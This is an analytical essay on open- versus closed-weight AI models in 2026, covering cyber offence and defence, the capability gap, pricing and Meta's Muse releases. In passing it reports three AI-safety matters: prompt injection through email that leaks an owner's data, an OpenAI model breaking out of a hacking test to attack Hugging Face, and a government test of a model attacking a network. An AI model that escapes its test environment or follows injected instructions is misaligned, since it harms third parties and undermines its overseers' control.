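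Another weakness of Reflection AI's standard for publishing Beam is that it compares the model's risk with that of similar open models, so it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each release were 10% more helpful to an attacker than the last, every one could pass as a negligible change, yet after ten releases the help available would be about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Comparing a model with what is already public makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equivalent, but somebody also has to track the cumulative increase in risk.

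### Whether AI favours attack or defence in software

Friedman has said more about hacking than about any other danger. At the Stripe event in April 2026, he described AI finding bugs that many human readers had missed. He said some of the reports might be exaggerated, but he had no doubt that models could search code all night. Companies used to hire specialists to attack their software occasionally, and he thought they would have to test it this way continuously. He expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, but he thought things would "get hacked constantly" until then.

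He is optimistic because a company can search its software before attackers get to use it. Suppose a program has 100 serious bugs, and a model that searches for one night has a 30% chance of finding each one. If the company fixes every bug it finds, about 70 remain after the first night and about 3 after the tenth. An attacker who then runs the same model for a night will find, on average, fewer than one. In general, a program that starts with *N* bugs has, on average, *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> left after *k* searches that each find a given bug with probability *p*.

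Real searches are less independent than this, since a model that misses a bug once may nearly always miss it. An attacker with a better model could still find the bug, so the defender needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, enough money for repeated searches, and programmers to make the repairs. A large software company has all of these, but a town council running a program that its supplier stopped maintaining years ago has none of them, and it can't hold the program back from release because it is already in use.

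After a supplier fixes a bug, its customers stay vulnerable until they install the fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. If attackers need sixty days to turn that information into a working attack, a hospital that takes ninety days to update is exposed to the attack for thirty days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for eighty-nine.

Friedman was discussing software security at this event and didn't say who should have model weights. His argument would still hold if companies searched their code with closed models. Mowshowitz, replying to Zuckerberg's claim that wide access favours defence, pointed out that Meta can protect its social networks because it has better tools than the people attacking them. Giving both sides the same model would remove that advantage.

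Open models were weaker than the best closed ones at hacking in the summer of 2026, but already good enough to do damage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test by British and American government testers in which Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about twenty hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no one defending it, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations, which are also least able to follow Friedman's advice.

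Friedman's argument for defence doesn't apply to biology. A company can delay releasing a program until it has fixed the bugs, but nobody can do the same for people's immune systems. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. Friedman didn't discuss biological attacks at the Stripe event.

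Friedman warned about AI agents, programs that use a model to take actions on a computer. Most people he knew let their coding agents work without asking permission for each step, which he said was "not safe right now". He admitted to being a little cavalier himself, but he wouldn't let an agent read an inbox that strangers could write to, because it might follow instructions in a stranger's email and give away its owner's personal information. He said even the most advanced models were still easy to trick this way.

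That weakness affects closed models as well as open ones, and a closed model can also do harm without an outsider tricking it. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke out of a test of its hacking abilities and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mowshowitz said on the podcast that the test environment was connected to the internet and that nobody had checked on it for a week. OpenAI's control of the weights didn't prevent the attack, but it meant the company could still change the model or stop running it afterwards.

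## Competition, decentralization and Meta's releases since Friedman joined

In 2023 Friedman expected AI to spread widely, and in 2024 he expected its price to keep falling by 90% a year. By late 2026 anyone could download models only months behind the best closed ones, and prices had fallen a lot, though more slowly than he predicted. Training a leading model is still so expensive that only a few very rich companies can afford it. Meta, where Friedman now works, is one of them. It publishes some of its models but keeps its best one closed.

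### How far open models trail

Estimates from the summer of 2026 put open models four to six months behind closed ones. Mozilla calculated a gap of about 4.4 months from data collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours on this measure.

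In Mozilla's fit, the length of tasks that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or about 1.74. When the best closed model can do twelve-hour tasks, the best open one should manage tasks of about seven hours. Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and would catch up in around eleven months if both trends held. Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, so these estimates are tentative.

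Mozilla reports that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months, on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On 1 September 2026 the gap was five points, or about two and a half months at the same rate. But the gap shrinks whenever someone releases a strong open model and grows again when a closed company responds, so a single date can mislead. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the gap at roughly six months, without tying that figure to a particular test. He says the gap has stayed about the same for several years, which is a reason to doubt that open models are about to catch up.

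These estimates compare released models. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, open models are three months further behind what that company has internally.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. On a test of work in a computer's command line, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 88.3 and the closed model Sol scored 88.8, a difference too small to mean much. K3 scored only 85 on the same test in Meta's comparison table, according to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Closed models have a clearer lead in professional knowledge work, where Anthropic's Fable 5 is 92 Elo points ahead of K3, meaning graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored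 41%.

Most of the leading open models are Chinese. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) names K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the top American systems. People outside China can run these models without permission, but they depend on a few Chinese companies, and the government that oversees those companies, for future models.

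Even so, having the weights can free people from a supplier's rules. When an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the site defended itself with a Chinese open-weights model because closed models came with restrictions on security work. Friedman's 2023 case was mostly about experimenting, but this example may better show why access matters to people who never change a model.

### Prices

According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. These are list prices, and a model that costs less per word can still cost more per finished job if it needs more attempts.

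Mozilla also tracked the cheapest model of about GPT-4's ability and found that its price fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, or about 66% a year. At the 90% a year Friedman forecast, it would have fallen more than five-thousandfold. He made his forecast partway through this period, so the comparison isn't exact, but his rate was much too fast for the period as a whole. In August 2026, though, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price.

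An open model pushes prices down because any company can host it, unless the licence forbids this. Suppose it costs $1 to process a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If one host charges $3, another can offer the same model for $2, and a third for $1.20. A company selling a closed model can charge only as much extra as customers think its advantages over the open one are worth.

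Usage figures suggest that many developers don't think it is worth much. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, reported that eight of its ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, and its figures leave out customers such as a bank that buys directly from OpenAI.

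A company can also start a price war with a closed model. Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model it released in July 2026, well below most comparable ones, and Zuckerberg said other labs charged "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on selling model access can't do. The software engineer Osmani repeats one user's guess that Meta set the price low because of pressure from GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. That evidence is anecdotal, and Meta could also have set a low price to win customers as a latecomer. Meta's pricing fits Friedman's 2024 forecast, which didn't depend on open weights.

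### Who pays for new models

Low prices for models help users but make it harder for developers to recover the cost of training. If a developer spends $1 billion on training and competition holds its profit to 20 cents per million tokens, it must sell five quadrillion tokens to break even. If it publishes the weights, companies that paid nothing towards the training can compete for those sales.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in July 2026 that open weights deter investment and could end with the state providing AI. Meta, at least, has kept investing. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the models it would pay for. Meta doesn't need to earn all of that back by selling access, since it can use AI to run its business and improve its products. Ball's argument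 best fits companies that sell only access, because they have more to fear from free competitors.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares training a model with writing open-source software. A programmer who contributes to Linux gives mainly time. Training also takes hardware and electricity, and volunteers can't supply enough of either for a leading model. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says open models may be "hitchhiking" on the closed companies' spending. This would be true if open-model developers rely on distillation, training one model on another's answers. People dispute how much distillation goes on.

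If open developers do depend heavily on distillation, a fall in closed companies' investment would eventually slow open models too. Artzi also thinks industrial policy probably helps explain the rise of open models in China, though outsiders can't tell how much money the companies get from the state. State support would keep open models coming even when selling them isn't profitable, but a government would then partly control the next generation.

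Friedman told Patel in 2023 that the cost of training was the one force he saw favouring concentration, and it has turned out to be a strong one. Open weights have decentralized the use of AI much more than its development. As Alexander notes, people with an open model can use it, but that doesn't make them a leading lab. Building a successor as good as next year's best models still takes billions of dollars.

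### Which Muse models Meta has opened

In July 2025, weeks after Friedman joined Meta, The New York Times reported that senior members of the new lab, including Alexandr Wang, had discussed giving up the company's most powerful open model in favour of a closed one. The report isn't evidence of what Friedman wanted.

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. It was available in Meta's own products, and selected partners could try a private preview of its API. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, though Meta said it hoped to open future versions. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first AI model without open weights. Osmani understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it, writing that many developers felt it as a loss because Llama had made open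 weights mainstream.

Since then Meta has published the weights of two Muse models and kept the others closed:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Can people download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 | July, August and September | No |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Yes, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | No |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Yes, under Meta's own licence |

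Meta sells access to Muse Spark 1.2 and has opened the weights of a separate model built from it, Muse Spark Open. The open model had extra safety training because people would run it without the protections of Meta's own services. Roboflow's *Meta Vision Models* (2026), a software company's catalogue, lists Muse Spark 1.2 as proprietary and Muse Spark Open as open. Press accounts of Muse Spark 1.2 are easy to misread on this point. In August, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open the weights of "a version" of it, while ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) said only that developers would get a way to access it.

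Muse Wonder is closed: Meta offers it only through a programming interface and its coding agent, Muse Code (*Muse Wonder*, 2026), and Roboflow's catalogue also lists it as unavailable to download. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed. Revenue may be another reason. Meta charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Muse Wonder, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta would find it hard to maintain Muse Wonder's higher price if other companies could host the model freely.

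Of the two open models, Muse Glimmer suits people who want to run a model on their own computer. Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model, and it has 30 billion weights. At four bits each, the weights take up about 15 gigabytes, so the model runs on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card. Anyone can change it and sell the result. It is Meta's closest current model to the one Friedman ran on his laptop in 2023.

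Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 1,600 gigabytes, so its weights must be stored in fewer bits to fit. At eight bits, the computers must read about 42 gigabytes for every token. Each can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if they take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. A small company could afford this setup, but few hobbyists could.

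In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on a set of office tasks, about twice the score of the American open model Inkling. It also beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools, but three Chinese models beat it at command-line work.

The licence limits how much the model can do for competition. According to Riley, a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its annual revenue passes $20 million. A large host therefore can't undercut Meta without Meta's consent. The licence also bars military and critical-infrastructure uses, so the model isn't open source in the strict sense.

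Meta released Muse Spark Open about two months after the closed model it came from, and three days after Muse Wonder. This sequence fits Wang's account that Meta sells its best model and publishes one it has already surpassed, though a single sequence of releases doesn't establish a policy. Tinkerers still get a strong model, and Meta has some time to see how people misuse the closed version before giving up control of the open one.

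### Zuckerberg's essay and the open letter

Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Muse Glimmer came out. He argues that the main danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that a few people or institutions will control it. He thinks that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and government, and concludes that companies should distribute AI as widely as possible.

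The lawyer example compares one owner with billions of owners and leaves out the cases in between. People could have equally good lawyers if five companies sold access to closed models at a low price. Much of what Zuckerberg promises is this kind of access, through free versions of Meta's agents and an auction for extra computing. Anyone could use these agents, but Meta could still change or withdraw them. The essay's only promise about open weights is that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models".

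Kitson sees a contrast between keeping Muse Wonder closed and Zuckerberg's warnings about labs that keep powerful models to themselves. The decision and the warnings are compatible if "to themselves" means refusing to let customers use a model at all. But the balance of power Zuckerberg describes would be more secure if people had copies that no company could switch off, and Meta doesn't offer such copies of its best model.

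Zuckerberg also wants American policy to favour open models. He says Chinese developers face fewer restrictions on training data, and he defends distillation by arguing that people may learn from anything they can observe. He opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks that would leave Americans with worse AI. Meta has a stake in these rules because it is trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

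Meta had already signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that a group of companies published on 24 July 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as led by Nvidia and Microsoft. The letter called on policymakers to promote open-weights models to keep the United States ahead in technology. It also argued that closed models aren't inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The original 25 signatories also included Hugging Face, Reflection and Mozilla, so Mozilla's figures on open models come from an organization that campaigns for them. The list later grew to 235 companies, with OpenAI joining late, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, but Anthropic did not sign.

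Artzi is sceptical of the motives on every side. Nvidia, for example, gains if many companies train and run models and none grows big enough to design its own chips. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. A long list of signatures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

The original signatories are all organizations, so the absence of Friedman's name isn't evidence of his opinion either way. Zuckerberg alone signed the essay, which doesn't mention Friedman. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worried him more than the specific risks other people talk about, whereas in 2023 Friedman said he was increasingly worried about accidents and misuse.

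Friedman does not appear to have commented publicly on which models Meta should open. Nobody asked him about it at the Stripe event in April 2026, the month Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model.
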